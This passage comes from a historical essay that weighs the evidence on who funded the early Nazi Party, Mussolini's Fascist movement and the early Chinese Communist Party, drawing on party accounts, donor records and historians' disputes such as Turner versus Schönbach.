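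Each section in effect kept two cash boxes, one of them for members' dues. Dues rose from 50 pfennigs a month in 1925 to 80 by late 1927. In most of Germany, local branches kept part of this money, but the Munich sections had to send all of it to national headquarters until the autumn of 1929. When the leader of the Schwabing section asked in 1925 to keep five pfennigs per member, Hitler and the party treasurer, Franz Xaver Schwarz, refused because headquarters needed the money.

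The other box held what the section earned for itself from collections, tickets and the sale of propaganda. These are Schwabing's approximate figures, in marks:

| Year | Income | Spending | From the collection box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 3,500 | 3,300 | 1,300 |
| 1926 | 3,600 | 3,400 | no annual total |
| 1927 | 1,600 | 1,300 | 380 |
| 1928 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 113 |
| 1929 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 230 |

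A collection box went round at members' meetings, and takings rose when Hitler was there. Social evenings were the other main source of income. On 11 May 1929 the section sold 174 tickets at 60 pfennigs, about the price of lunch in a Munich inn, and 72 programmes at 20 pfennigs. With gifts and the collection box, the evening brought in 155 marks before costs, or 14% of the year's income. Other events lost money. In November 1925 the Inner City section drew 250 people to a commemoration of the putsch, but it took 8.85 marks and paid 44 for the band.

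These accounts support the view that the party lived on small contributions, but they would not necessarily show a rich donor's gifts. The Spaten brewery gave the Schwabing section 50 marks for a spring festival in 1925. The section's leaders mentioned the gift at a committee meeting, but it does not appear in the otherwise meticulous cash book. A year later, Munich supporters gave about 11,000 marks to rebuild the party's headquarters, although Schwabing sent the national leadership only 300 marks that year. If all eleven sections had sent as much, they would have supplied 3,300 marks, or 30% of the total. Most of the rest probably went directly to headquarters from people whose names nobody recorded, some of whom must have been well off.

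### Emil Kirdorf's 100,000 marks

Hitler also looked for money in the Ruhr. Emil Kirdorf, who had spent half a century building up one of Germany's largest coal companies, heard him speak in Essen in April 1927. Kirdorf joined the party that August and in October invited other industrialists to his villa to meet Hitler.

Emil Kirdorf resigned from the Nazi Party in August 1928, a year after joining, because he thought its propaganda was too hostile to capitalism. He still admired Hitler, and a Nazi newspaper printed his letter of praise a year after he resigned. Historians long treated him as a loyal early backer, until Henry Turner, an American historian at Yale, corrected this in *Emil Kirdorf and the Nazi Party* (1968).

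Historians disagree about whether the coal industrialist Emil Kirdorf gave the Nazi Party 100,000 marks in 1927. *Hitler and the German Coal Industrialists* (Schönbach, 2024) accepts the story because it is supported by three sources that the paper treats as independent. Joseph Goebbels, the party's propaganda chief, recorded in 1936 that Hitler had once been ready to shoot himself over unpaid bills until Kirdorf helped. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect, later told almost the same story. But both men had heard it from Hitler, so their accounts are not independent of each other. The third source is August Heinrichsbauer, a lobbyist who passed industry's money to the Nazis and published his account in 1948.

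The two witnesses' accounts are still some evidence, and the sum would have mattered, since it roughly equals an estimate of the party's whole budget for 1927. But Otto Dietrich, the Nazi press chief, wrote after the war that Hitler's friendship with Kirdorf brought no material support worth mentioning. Kirdorf was also not a generous giver. In 1922 he gave the Pan-German League 1,000 marks, already devalued by inflation, when many less prominent members were giving 10,000 or more.

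Schönbach argues that Kirdorf was too poor by 1927 to have paid from his own pocket, so the money probably came from the Ruhr mining association, where he still sat on the executive committee. He cites no ledger entry for such a payment. The gift is plausible but not established.

### How the party earned money, 1930–32

The party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 18% in September 1930. It had about 800,000 members in 1931, and many more people came to its meetings. *Die Selbstfinanzierung der NSDAP 1930-1932* (Matzerath and Turner, 1977) is a study of how the party financed itself.

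The Nazi Party made money from its propaganda by charging people to attend its meetings. According to Prussian police files that Turner used, one meeting in the 1930 campaign made a profit of 10,000 marks, about half of what the police thought an ordinary party could run its entire campaign on. The Prussian Interior Ministry's *Denkschrift des preussischen Innenministeriums ueber die nationalsozialistische Agitation* (1930), included in German History in Documents and Images, reported several meetings almost every day even in small districts.

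The party also raised money from its followers by selling insignia to members, and daggers, brass knuckles and first-aid kits to the SA, its private army of storm troopers. Martin Bormann, later Hitler's secretary, ran a compulsory insurance fund that charged each member 30 pfennigs a month and paid for injuries in street fights. If all 800,000 members had paid, the premiums would have come to 2.9 million marks a year. The actual total must have been lower, since the Munich police had estimated in 1929 that at most 60% of members kept up even their ordinary dues.

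From September 1932 each member of the SA, the party's storm troopers, paid his local branch 60 pfennigs a month in dues plus a 20-pfennig surcharge for the SA. The branch had to pass on the surcharge and send 70 pfennigs to regional and national headquarters, so it lost 10 pfennigs a month on each man.

In Munich the party also sold donation stamps, most for 10 pfennigs each. Collectors had to take at least 1.50 marks' worth at a time, and some branches may have rewarded the best sellers with free entry to meetings. Door-to-door collecting was illegal for most of the year, but members did it anyway. One woman raised about 30 marks in one Munich neighbourhood in July 1932. A policeman's wife told investigators she had given partly to be left in peace.

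By then the members had little left to give. The party had fought one election after another that year, and the Munich region had already demanded 4 marks from each member in special levies, four hours' pay for an unskilled worker. When it asked for another 3 marks in the autumn, only about 11% of its 19,800 members seem to have paid. In November one of the region's departments complained that the regional leadership had no patrons worth mentioning.

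The party made up much of the shortfall with credit. By the spring of 1932 it ran 49 daily newspapers, which sold advertising as well as copies, but almost all Nazi papers were deep in debt. Estimates of the party's total debts around the start of 1933 range from 12 million to 20 million marks. These figures are unaudited, but they suggest that printers, landlords and other creditors financed the party on a large scale, intentionally or not.

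### Turner's case

Turner's *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985), still the standard work, argues that members and supporters paid for most of the party's rise, and that large companies gave chiefly to its conservative and liberal rivals. As Raico summarises it, the Nazis copied the Social Democrats' fundraising methods but used them on richer followers.

Turner accepted that some business money reached the Nazis. Most of it came from smaller firms and from managers acting on their own account. The big companies often gave money as insurance, and an executive of the chemical company IG Farben told the Nuremberg tribunal that such gifts were premiums paid to several parties at once. Turner also stressed that rich sympathisers sought out the Nazis after the party had become a major force without their help.

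The historian Henry Ashby Turner found only one powerful industrialist among the about 25 businessmen listed as attending the rally of right-wing groups at Bad Harzburg in October 1931. This was Ernst Brandi, chairman of the Ruhr mining association. Turner traced the list to a single news agency report. Writers had long seen the rally as an alliance between Hitler and big business.

Hitler's speech to the Industry Club in Düsseldorf in January 1932 owed its reputation as a triumph mostly to a 1934 book by Dietrich. In an account published in 1955, Dietrich wrote that a collection at the door had raised insignificant sums. Turner preferred the later version. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books, who admired Turner's book, pointed out that by the 1950s Dietrich had his own reasons to play down businessmen's enthusiasm for Hitler.

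Turner argues that Hitler gave these speeches to stop big business from opposing him, even if they brought in little money. According to III Publishing's notes on Turner's book, Hitler told his economic adviser Otto Wagener that he doubted the party could come to power if the industrialists resisted it.

### The case for the industrialists' guilt

George Hallgarten, a German émigré historian, argued in the 1950s that heavy industry backed Hitler, especially firms in financial trouble. In one of his most striking documents, from 1923, the magnate Hugo Stinnes said Germany needed a dictator who could "speak the language of the people". Stinnes died the next year, so the remark is better evidence of a wish for dictatorship than of support for Hitler.

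Dirk Stegmann, a West German historian, brought company papers into the debate in the 1970s. His best-known document is a report from November 1932, according to which nearly all the industrialists at a meeting in Düsseldorf wanted Hitler appointed chancellor. The report is contemporary and confidential, but it gives one man's impression of the meeting. A month earlier, the Nazi leader in Munich had attacked industrialists in print for supporting Hitler's rival, Chancellor Franz von Papen.

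Errors in David Abraham's 1981 book on the collapse of German democracy weakened this side of the debate. Turner and others found misquoted and misattributed documents in it, and Abraham largely admitted the errors. One critic counted mistakes on 98 of its 327 pages. Only part of Abraham's broader argument, which was about conflicts between economic interests, depended on the disputed documents.

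Karsten Schönbach revived the case in several works, most recently in October 2024, drawing on the records of the coal companies and their associations. He argues that Turner underestimated the coal industrialists by treating them as minor figures. In fact, the same men ran the mining association and the big steel companies. Albert Vögler and Fritz Thyssen both sat on the association's board and also headed United Steel, which made about 40% of Germany's steel.

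Schönbach's most important finding is a secret political fund. The mining association charged its members 12 pfennigs per ton of coal they dug, which he calculates raised more than 10 million marks a year, and it left 80% of its income out of its official statements. Turner had dismissed an older story about a coal levy for the Nazis because Kirdorf, who supposedly set up that levy, had already left the coal cartel by then. That objection does not apply to the levy Schönbach describes, which a different body collected at a different rate.

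The association did give some of its money to the Nazis. In June 1931 its managing director wrote to Brandi that Alfred Hugenberg, the leader of the rival German National People's Party, was worried about the association's "large donations" to Hitler. The letter is strong evidence because he and Brandi both knew what the association was paying. But it gives no figure, and a rival party leader might call almost any donation large.

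A police report of January 1931 describes Hitler's visits to Essen, where he assured industrialists that he did not mean his anti-capitalist propaganda, and mentions gifts of 700,000 and 400,000 marks. The report does not establish when the money arrived. If it arrived before the election of September 1930, it would be the strongest evidence against Turner. Schönbach himself considers the document authentic but doubts the exact sums.

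He is on firmer ground for 1932, where he lists the following payments from the Ruhr:

| Payment | Marks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Otto Wolff, industrialist | 185,800 | His own list, October 1933 |
| Colliery association | 150,000 | Minutes, June 1932 |
| Fritz Thyssen | 100,000 | Another industrialist's unpublished manuscript |
| Industrial election fund | 100,000 | Heinrichsbauer's book, 1948 |
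| Friedrich Flick, industrialist | about 100,000 | His affidavit, 1946 |
| Ruhr money passed on by Walther Funk | 30,000 | An industrialist's interrogation, 1947 |

The total is about 665,000 marks, or 3.7 million euros today, adjusted for consumer prices. The only source from 1932 is the colliery association's minutes, which account for less than a quarter of the total. Wolff drew up his list when businessmen had reason to exaggerate their support for the Nazis, and Flick made his statement when they had reason to minimise it. Some entries may also overlap.

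The true total could easily be higher. Brandi told a party official in 1934 that donors had given some sums on condition of secrecy, so any count would be incomplete. IG Farben left its political donations out of its books, although the SA's records show that it paid.

### What Thyssen's memoir is worth

Much of the popular belief that big business bought Hitler comes from *I Paid Hitler* (1941), the supposed memoirs of Fritz Thyssen. Thyssen had certainly supported Hitler. He spoke up for him among industrialists, gave them copies of *Mein Kampf*, and attended a Nazi rally in Dortmund as a guest in 1931. After breaking with the regime in 1939, he fled abroad and dictated material to Emery Reves, a journalist and literary agent, who turned it into a book. Thyssen never approved the finished text, and the Nazis were holding him prisoner by the time Reves published it.

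Turner considered much of Thyssen's memoir to be of dubious authenticity. According to the memoir, Thyssen gave the party a million marks in total. At his denazification trial in 1948, he estimated one of the payments it describes at 150,000 marks and said the money had come from a family steel company. As a defendant he had reason to choose his words carefully, but the testimony was at least in his own words. The memoir is useful for identifying payments to investigate, but none of its figures should be accepted without other evidence.

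### How large was industry's share?

Schönbach calculates that the 665,000 marks from the Ruhr in 1932 equalled 34% of the national leadership's income from dues, and that the known industrial money equalled about 60%. Both percentages leave out income other than dues and count only the 40% of dues that reached national headquarters. The Ruhr's gifts equalled 14% of all the dues that members paid, about 4.8 million marks, and 2% of his estimate of the party's total spending, 34 million marks.

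The Munich accounts show that the party had another important source of income besides dues and rich donors. The sections there had to hand over all their dues and lived entirely on collections, tickets and small gifts, which never appeared in the national total for dues. Schönbach thinks the party had no such source, so he takes the gap between 4.8 million and 34 million as proof that rich donors must have paid. His calculation also ignores credit. If the party owed even 12 million marks, its debts were 18 times the gifts he has traced for 1932.

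His argument has some force, though. Spending of 34 million marks comes to more than 40 marks for each of 800,000 members, at a time when most members in Munich would not pay an extra 3 marks. Audiences and creditors must have covered a great deal, and nobody has accounts that show how much. But to fill the whole gap, Ruhr industry would have had to give more than 40 times what Schönbach has found.

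Funding for rival parties is just as hard to measure. The Ruhr gifts to the Nazis traced for 1932 add up to less than 7% of the estimated annual income from the coal levy. Either the mining association gave the Nazis far more than anyone has documented, or it spent most of its money on other things. Turner's finding that business preferred the conservative parties supports the second explanation. Hugenberg's complaint does too, since he evidently expected his own party to come first.

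### Cash or political help?

Turner and his critics are partly arguing about different questions. Turner asked whether big business paid for Hitler's rise, and on the surviving evidence he was mostly right that it did not. His critics also ask whether industrialists helped to destroy German democracy, which can't be determined from a list of donations.

Many of the industrialists wanted to be rid of parliamentary government. In 1924 Vögler publicly called for a state that stood above the parties. Funk was a journalist who had carried money from industry to the party and later became Hitler's economics minister. In June 1945 he gave Allied interrogators the names of ten Ruhr industrialists who had favoured the Nazis and four who had kept their distance. The four included Gustav Krupp, the arms manufacturer, and Paul Reusch, head of another of the largest Ruhr companies.

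The evidence that they helped make Hitler chancellor is thinner. Günther Gereke, an official close to President Paul von Hindenburg, wrote in a memoir published in 1970 that Vögler, Thyssen and the steel executive Fritz Springorum had urged the president to appoint Hitler in January 1933. Springorum's letter to Papen of 24 January 1933 is a better source. In it he asked for a stable national government "with the inclusion of the NSDAP" (the Nazi Party). Schönbach takes this to mean a government under Hitler. That may be right, but the words would also fit a conservative cabinet with a few Nazi ministers.

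The decisive talks began on 4 January 1933 at the Cologne house of the banker Kurt von Schröder, where Papen and Hitler discussed bringing down the government. Turner showed that Schröder was a fairly minor banker who knew both men and did not speak for German finance. Papen then persuaded Hindenburg to appoint Hitler. Industrialists had helped to create a political system in which a few men around an old president could choose the chancellor. This contributed seriously to the end of democracy, but they could do it without preferring Hitler, and many of them had backed Papen's attempt to govern without him.

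### The meeting of 20 February 1933

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and called an election for 5 March. On 20 February about 25 leading industrialists and financiers met him at the official residence of Hermann Göring, his closest ally in the cabinet. Hitler told them that private enterprise could not survive under democracy, and then left. Göring promised that the March election would be the last for ten years, probably for a hundred. Hjalmar Schacht, a former president of the central bank, then asked for money, and those present set up a campaign fund of three million marks.

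Springorum reported to Reusch the next day that Hitler had probably won the complete approval of everyone present. Schönbach uses the letter to show that the Ruhr contributed a million marks to the fund, 50 percent more than all the payments he traced from the region in 1932. IG Farben, which the Nazis had singled out for attack a few years earlier, paid 400,000 marks.

The best-documented case of big business financing Hitler came three weeks after he took office, when he could already use his power as chancellor to help or hurt the donors. The party badly needed the money because it was in debt and had lost 34 seats in the previous election. The donations helped pay for a campaign in which the Nazis won 44% of the vote. But by then the Nazis could also use the state radio and controlled the Prussian police, and the government had suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire of 27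 February.

### What the stock market knew

In *Betting on Hitler* (2008), Ferguson and Voth used share prices to study companies' links to the Nazi Party. They covered 751 companies on the Berlin stock exchange from April 1932 to May 1933. They counted a company as connected if one of its executives or supervisory board members had given money to the party, Hitler or Göring, or had given political help at an important moment. Such help included joining a group that advised Hitler on economics or signing a petition to make him chancellor.

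By this definition, about one company in seven was connected, but these were mostly big companies and made up more than half of the market's value. Between 10 January and 10 March 1933, their shares rose by about 7% on average, while the rest hardly moved. After allowing for differences between industries and other factors, Ferguson and Voth put the advantage at 5% to 8%. In the two months before 10 January, connected shares had risen only slightly more than the others.

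The study shows that Nazi sympathies extended beyond a few eccentrics such as Kirdorf and Thyssen, and that investors expected companies' links to the party to be profitable under the new government. It does not measure how much anyone paid. A single donor who sat on several supervisory boards could make several companies count as connected, even if none of them had given any money.

The definition also includes men who attended the meeting of 20 February, when Hitler was already chancellor. Göring presumably invited many of them because they ran large companies, so their attendance is weak evidence that they had supported the party earlier. Ferguson and Voth got similar results with narrower definitions. This strengthens their finding about share prices but doesn't show how large the donations were.

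### When outside help mattered

The army's help in 1919 and 1920 probably made the most difference for the money. It brought Hitler into the party and helped to buy the newspaper while the movement was still tiny, and a cautious officer could have stopped both. Kirdorf's 100,000 marks, if he gave them, might have saved the party from bankruptcy in 1927. But the party had lived on collection boxes for years, and it might have survived its debts without him.

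Industry's regular payments probably explain little of the Nazis' growth. According to Heinrichsbauer, they began in the spring of 1931, about half a year after the party's electoral breakthrough. The party's vote rose to 37% in July 1932 but fell in November, when its members were exhausted and its debts were mounting. The party also raised money by selling 10-pfennig stamps to policemen's wives, which suggests that it did not have the Ruhr industrialists' full financial support.

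## Who paid for Mussolini's newspaper and the early Fascists?

When Benito Mussolini founded the Fascist movement in March 1919, other people had been helping to pay for his newspaper for more than four years. Italian industrialists helped to start it, French money very probably kept it going, and British intelligence began paying him £100 a week in 1917. Mussolini's backers paid him before he had a party, whereas most of Hitler's known business donors gave only after his party had grown, so Mussolini's case better supports the idea that rich patrons can create a movement.

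### Leaving the Socialists

In the summer of 1914 Mussolini edited *Avanti!*, the daily paper of the Italian Socialist Party. In July he threatened that workers would use violence if the government took Italy into the war. Foreign socialists from both sides of the war soon came to lobby his party. *I rapporti tra PSI e SFIO nel periodo della neutralità italiana (1914-1915)* (Marcobelli, 2019) describes a visit in late August by Albert Südekum, a German Social Democrat who had already acted as a go-between for Germany's chancellor. Südekum met Mussolini and other leaders and urged them to keep Italy neutral. In November Jules Destrée, a Belgian socialist, toured Italy to argue for joining the Allies.

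By then Mussolini had changed his mind. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Mussolini, Benito*, he told the staff of *Avanti!* in mid-September that only war could bring about a revolution in Italy. On 7 October the Bologna newspaper *Il Resto del Carlino* printed an open letter accusing him of hiding his real opinions. On 18 October he called in *Avanti!* for an end to "absolute" neutrality, and two days later he resigned as editor.

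The first issue of his own paper, *Il Popolo d'Italia*, came out on 15 November. His old comrades wanted to know who was paying for it, and the party expelled him before the end of the month. Centro Studi Ustica, a local-history society, links the expulsion directly to the money.

### Naldi and the industrialists

Mussolini needed a press, newsprint, staff and distributors for his new daily, and he had no fortune. Filippo Naldi, who ran the Bologna newspaper that had just mocked Mussolini, helped him find all four. An entrepreneur named Giuseppe Pontremoli reportedly advanced 20,000 lire for the press, about 96,000 euros today.

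Naldi also had contacts among businessmen who wanted Italy in the war or expected orders from it. The usual list of donors includes Carlo Esterle of the Edison electricity company, Giovanni Agnelli of Fiat, Pio Perrone of the arms maker Ansaldo, and Emilio Bruzzone, who had interests in steel and sugar. Much of this rests on what Naldi said decades later, though he was in a position to know and the companies had an obvious motive. There is good evidence that Naldi organised help and that industrialists gave some of it, but the evidence that any particular man contributed is weaker, and there is no reliable figure for what each paid.

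### French money

1914-1918-Online names three more sources that Mussolini concealed: the French, his wealthy lover Margherita Sarfatti and "possibly" Russian agents. The claim about the French is much stronger than the one about Russian agents, which is uncertain.

Jules Guesde, a Socialist leader and minister in France's war government, said publicly in November 1914 that Italian Socialists had a duty to support intervention. The French Socialist newspaper *L'Humanité* had already reprinted Mussolini's article calling for an end to neutrality, three days after it appeared. According to later accounts, French socialists and officials, including Guesde's assistant Charles Dumas, passed money to Mussolini. Many of these accounts came from his enemies while he was dictator, and they give different amounts.

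The best-known supposed courier is Marcel Cachin, a French socialist who later became a leading Communist. Marcobelli dates his meeting with Mussolini to 19 April 1915, five months after the paper's first issue, so any money he brought on that trip came too late to found it. A French subsidy is very likely, but its size is unknown, and it probably did more to keep the paper running than to start it.

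Mussolini's remark to his staff in mid-September came before any payment that historians have dated, which suggests that he changed his mind before he found backers and that their money did not buy his opinions. The order is not certain, because nobody knows exactly when he and Naldi began to talk. In either case, the backers got a well-known revolutionary making the case for war to the left, which an ordinary conservative paper could not offer. *Il Popolo d'Italia* called itself a "socialist daily" until the summer of 1918.

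The paper did not win most Italians over to the war. Cachin himself reported in *L'Humanité* that the overwhelming majority did not want it. A handful of ministers, with the king's support, signed a secret treaty with the Allies on 26 April, a week after Cachin met Mussolini. Mussolini's campaign helped fill the streets with demonstrators in May and put pressure on a reluctant parliament, but the government had already committed itself.

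Prezioso's *Interventionism (Italy)* dates the pro-war groups that gathered around Mussolini, called Fasci, to November 1914. The war scattered most of their members, including Mussolini, into the army.

### A hundred pounds a week

Samuel Hoare, a Conservative member of parliament, headed British intelligence in the Russian capital in 1916. The next year he moved to Italy to run a military mission under MI5, Britain's domestic security service. Cambridge University Library's *Samuel Hoare* explains that the British feared Italy might leave the war, because the Austrians and Germans had routed its army at Caporetto and the Bolsheviks were already taking Russia out. Hoare's job was to help keep Italy fighting.

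Peter Martland, a Cambridge historian, made the details of the payments public in 2009. *How Mussolini Once Worked for British Intelligence* (Cooper, 2009) reports Martland's finding that Hoare authorised £100 a week for Mussolini. CBS News' *Benito Mussolini Was Once a British Agent* notes that Hoare had written in his memoirs 55 years earlier that Mussolini was a paid agent, and that Martland found more in Hoare's papers. Cambridge University Library, which now holds those papers, gives the same weekly sum in *A Letter from Sir Mansfield Cumming to ‘My dear Hoare’*.

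Hoare's account is the best evidence for any foreign payment to Mussolini, because Hoare authorised it. But his memoirs and papers are not independent of each other, and evidence from Mussolini's side is missing. Hoare had little reason to invent the payment. By the 1950s people mostly remembered him for a 1935 plan that would have given Mussolini much of Ethiopia, and an earlier connection with the dictator could only embarrass him further.

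The payments seem to have begun in the autumn of 1917 and continued for at least a year, which would total £5,200 or more, roughly 200,000 lire at the time. Each week's money equalled the cover price of about 38,000 newspapers, or some 6,000 for each day the paper came out, a substantial subsidy for a struggling daily.

Martland called Mussolini's £100 a week less than petty cash for Britain, whose war cost £4 million a day. At £28 million a week, Mussolini received about one pound in every 280,000 that Britain spent on the war (the Reuters story gives the weekly cost as 13 million, which does not fit the daily figure). Britain had far stronger ways to influence Italy. Degli Esposti (2015), in *War Finance (Italy)*, shows that the Italian state paid for the war mostly by borrowing and came to depend more and more on Allied loans, at first from Britain.

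In return, Mussolini printed pro-war propaganda. According to La Gazzetta del Mezzogiorno's *Mussolini an MI5 agent in 1917*, his main task was to keep pacifists, including his former comrades, from stopping work in the munitions factories. He also sent army veterans to beat up peace protesters in Milan, which Martland sees as a rehearsal for the Blackshirts, the Fascists' later street fighters. Martland suspects that Mussolini spent much of the money on mistresses, but this is speculation.

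Mussolini had already been arguing for the war for three years when Britain was paying him, so the subsidy can hardly have changed his position, though it may have let him print more copies and hire more thugs. It also did not decide whether Italy fought on. In November 1917 the army held a new line on the river Piave under a new commander, and British and French divisions came to support it. The payments did not secure Mussolini's lasting loyalty, since he declared war on Britain in 1940.

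### A newspaper looking for a movement

On 1 August 1918 Mussolini dropped the word "socialist" from the front page and began calling his paper the daily of "combatants and producers". According to *Mussolini e il «programma» di San Sepolcro* (1963), the change signaled that he now wanted to reach soldiers and the modern industrial middle class. The word "producers" was convenient because it could include both factory workers and factory owners. Ansaldo, which had grown enormously on war orders, was by then one of the paper's important supporters.

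Seven months later Mussolini launched the Fasci Italiani di Combattimento in a hall that belonged to a Milan businessmen's association. He already had a daily newspaper, an office, a salary and useful contacts, a good deal more than Anton Drexler had when he started out in a Munich hotel.

It did Mussolini very little good at first. In the election of November 1919, his list won fewer than 5,000 of about 270,000 votes in Milan and no seats. The Socialists won 156 seats nationally. According to their own records, the Fascists had 31 branches and 870 members by the end of the year, far below even the revised figure of 17,000 members that they gave for October.

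The Fascists were short of money, which led to a scandal. That autumn the newspaper had collected donations for Gabriele D'Annunzio, the nationalist poet who had seized the Adriatic port of Fiume. Two journalists who had left the paper accused Mussolini of using some of the money for his election campaign. He admitted that part of it had gone to armed men he had brought to Milan, but maintained that D'Annunzio had agreed. The movement would not have needed these donations if it had had generous patrons.

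### The landowners

The Fascists' fortunes changed in the autumn and winter of 1920 in the Po valley, the rich farmland of northern Italy. Socialist unions there controlled much of the hiring on large farms, and the Socialist Party had just won most of the local councils in Emilia. Fascist squads began to burn union offices, beat organisers and force labourers into new unions acceptable to the landowners.

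Landowners paid for much of this. Their provincial associations collected money from members, in some places at a set rate per hectare, and passed it to the nearest squad. They also lent cars, fed the men and supplied some of their sons as recruits. The payments were local and often in kind, so nobody has a reliable national total. The evidence for the practice is strong, because police reports, local newspapers and complaints from Fascists all describe it.

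One of the complaints came from Ferrara, where the landowners' association adopted a small Fascist branch that soon dominated the province. Olao Gaggioli, who had founded the branch, protested that it was turning into a bodyguard for profiteers.

The money also made local leaders less dependent on Mussolini. Other people were paying most of the Fascist squads, which he did not control even though he controlled the newspaper. In August 1921 he signed a truce with the Socialists. The provincial bosses, whose landowning backers had no interest in one, refused to accept it. Mussolini resigned from the movement's executive in protest, but by November he had returned and dropped the agreement.

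### Industry and banks

Industrialists became more willing to fund the Fascists after workers occupied factories across northern Italy in September 1920. In a 1964 archival study of contributions to the party, Mussolini's biographer Renzo De Felice showed that companies gave most of the money recorded at party headquarters, with smaller amounts from individuals, banks and insurers.

The study runs to 1924, so its later figures include money given after Mussolini became prime minister in October 1922. The employers' national confederation formally agreed to help finance the Fascist election campaign only in 1924. Before Mussolini took office, firms and local associations seem more to have been buying protection separately, and some also paid other parties. Headquarters accounts also omit what landowners gave directly to squads, so they overstate industry's share.

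Dealers who made fortunes after 1920 from the sale of the army's surplus stores were another group of backers, and some had close links with Fascists. Historians have written much more about landowners and factory owners, so the surviving lists of respectable companies may leave out some backers.

The decline of Ansaldo, the Fascists' early patron, is a rough test of how much the movement depended on it. The company was close to ruin by the end of 1921, and the bank behind it failed that December, but the Fascists kept growing through 1922.

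### Lorries, rifles and a blind eye

Sympathetic army officers let squads take rifles from military stores and use lorries. Squads needed transport to gather men from several towns and strike a village before anyone could organise its defence. Police often stood by or searched only the Socialists for weapons. The government in Rome repeatedly ordered local officials to disarm the squads, with little effect.

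An incident at Sarzana, in Liguria, suggests how much this tolerance helped the Fascists. On 21 July 1921 about 500 of them arrived to free comrades from the town's jail. A captain of the carabinieri, the military police, met them with about a dozen men, who opened fire. The Fascists fled, and local people killed several of them in the countryside.

The Fascists also received political help from the country's leaders. Prime Minister Giovanni Giolitti included them in his electoral alliance in May 1921, hoping to tame them. *Verso il regime* (Pasquinucci, 1995) treats the election of 35 Fascist deputies as decisive in making the movement an established part of politics. In October 1922 the army had enough troops around Rome to stop the badly armed columns marching on it. The cabinet asked for martial law, but the king refused to sign the decree, which helped the Fascists more than any donation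 on record. The next day he invited Mussolini to form a government.

### Did the backers create Fascism?

Communist writers between the wars often described Fascism as something that capitalists had made for their own defence. The usual reply is that businessmen paid for a movement that was already growing. The membership figures give each side some support:

| Date | Members | Outside support by then |
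|---|---|---|
| November 1914 | No Fascist movement yet | Naldi, industrialists, probably France |
| Late 1917 | No Fascist movement yet | Britain, Ansaldo |
| December 1919 | 870 | The newspaper and a few business friends |
| December 1920 | About 20,000 | First large payments from landowners |
| May 1921 | 187,588 | Landowners, industry, local officials, Giolitti |
| Autumn 1922 | About 300,000 | The same, and then the king |

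Mussolini passes the timing test for having a sponsor, because the money came first. But five years of subsidy produced a newspaper and 870 members, so it was not enough to create a mass movement. The reply that backers were paying for growth already under way fits most of industry's contributions. It fits the landowners badly, because their money arrived in the same months as the growth, and in places such as Ferrara they took over branches that had hardly begun.

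The landowners' money cannot have been the only cause of the Fascists' success, since it arrived together with official tolerance and a widespread fear of revolution. In *Eutanasia della democrazia*, Paolo Nello argues that Fascism was on the rise by January 1921 but that its victory was not certain even after the March on Rome. He blames that victory on Fascism's allies, complicit officials and the mistakes of its opponents.

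The early subsidies probably mattered most in determining who led the movement. Even without them, landowners would have hired somebody to break the unions in 1920, and there were plenty of angry veterans to hire. D'Annunzio was far more famous than Mussolini and had an armed following. But Mussolini had a daily newspaper in Milan through which he could reach scattered squads all over the country. He had kept it going through the war partly because industrialists and foreign governments helped pay its bills.

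## How much of the early Chinese Communist Party's income came from Moscow?

Moscow supplied nearly all the money that the Chinese Communist Party's leaders spent in the party's first years, and paid them a regular subsidy until about 1931. By then the party controlled territory where it could take what it needed.

### The first cells

The first Chinese Communists struggled to pay for a monthly publication, whereas Mussolini had a daily newspaper before he had a party. Their first cell probably formed in Shanghai in August 1920, according to Saich's *Through the Past Darkly*. Cells in five more cities followed, mostly growing out of existing radical study groups. According to Pei Yiran's study of the party's early funding, *中共初期經費來源* (2011), Li Dazhao, the librarian of Peking University, gave the Beijing group 80 of the 300 yuan he earned each month. The yuan was a silver coin worth a little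 over half a US dollar.

Gregori Voitinsky, a Russian agent, had reached China that spring. His employers, the Siberian office of the Russian party, sent an envoy to Shanghai with $100,000 worth of diamonds to sell to fund the work. By his own account, Voitinsky helped set up a printing shop and a news agency that supplied 31 newspapers. He left at the end of the year, and the work almost stopped. Li Hanjun, who was running the Shanghai group, told his comrade Bao Huiseng that he could not carry on without people or money. Bao offered to fetch the group's leader, Chen Duxiu, from Canton, but could not afford the fare until a friend gave him 15 yuan.

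The Soviet government funded foreign revolutionaries as official policy. *An Appropriation for the Support of World Revolution* (1917), a decree by Lenin and Trotsky dated seven weeks after the Bolsheviks took power, granted two million roubles to the international revolutionary movement. The government printed the decree in its official gazette but kept the individual payments secret.

In April 1921 the Comintern sent Henk Sneevliet, a Dutch communist who went by Maring, to Shanghai, where he arrived in June. Delegates to the party's founding congress each received 100 yuan for the journey. By Pei's figures, this was nearly a year's pay for Mao Zedong, a delegate who ran a primary school. Bao later guessed that without Maring the congress would have been delayed by a year or two. That seems reasonable, since the cells already existed but could barely afford train fares.

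### Chen's accounts

The earliest full accounts are in a report that Chen sent to the Comintern on 30 June 1922. *1920－1940年代莫斯科為中共提供財政援助情況概述*, by the Chinese historian Yang Kuisong (2004), begins its reconstruction of Moscow's aid with this report. The party's central office spent 17,655 yuan from October 1921 to June 1922. The Comintern had provided 16,655 yuan of this, or 94%, and the party had raised the other 1,000.

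About 10,000 yuan went on organising workers, 3,000 on printed matter and 1,600 on repairs to the printing shop. A labour congress cost a little over 1,000, enough to use up everything the party had raised itself. The party had about 170 members, so the central office spent roughly 100 yuan per member in nine months. At the end of the decade, full-time staff at headquarters received 25 yuan a month, about an ordinary worker's wage.

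Chen was writing to the people who had sent the money, so he could hardly misstate how much he had received. But his accounts cover only the central office. The Hunan branch raised about half its money locally in 1923, so the external share for the whole party was probably somewhat lower than 94%.

### From hundreds of yuan to hundreds of thousands

Yang warns that no complete set of accounts is possible, because too many Soviet bodies paid for too many things. These are his rough totals for the party's general funds:

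| Year | Party funds, in yuan | Members | Yuan per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–22 | 6,600, without labour work | 170 | 40 |
| 1922–23 | 15,000 | 380 | 40 |
| 1924 | 35,000 | 700 | 50 |
| 1925 | 40,000 | 900 | 40 |
| 1926 | 72,000 | 10,000 | 7 |
| 1927 | 180,000 | 58,000 | 3 |
| 1928 | 440,000 | 130,000 | 3 |

The 1925 membership figure dates from before that summer's strikes and protests against foreign powers, which brought in thousands of recruits. Membership rose about elevenfold between 1925 and 1926, while funds less than doubled. The money helped to support the organisers who recruited these people, but a jump in funding cannot explain the party's sudden growth.

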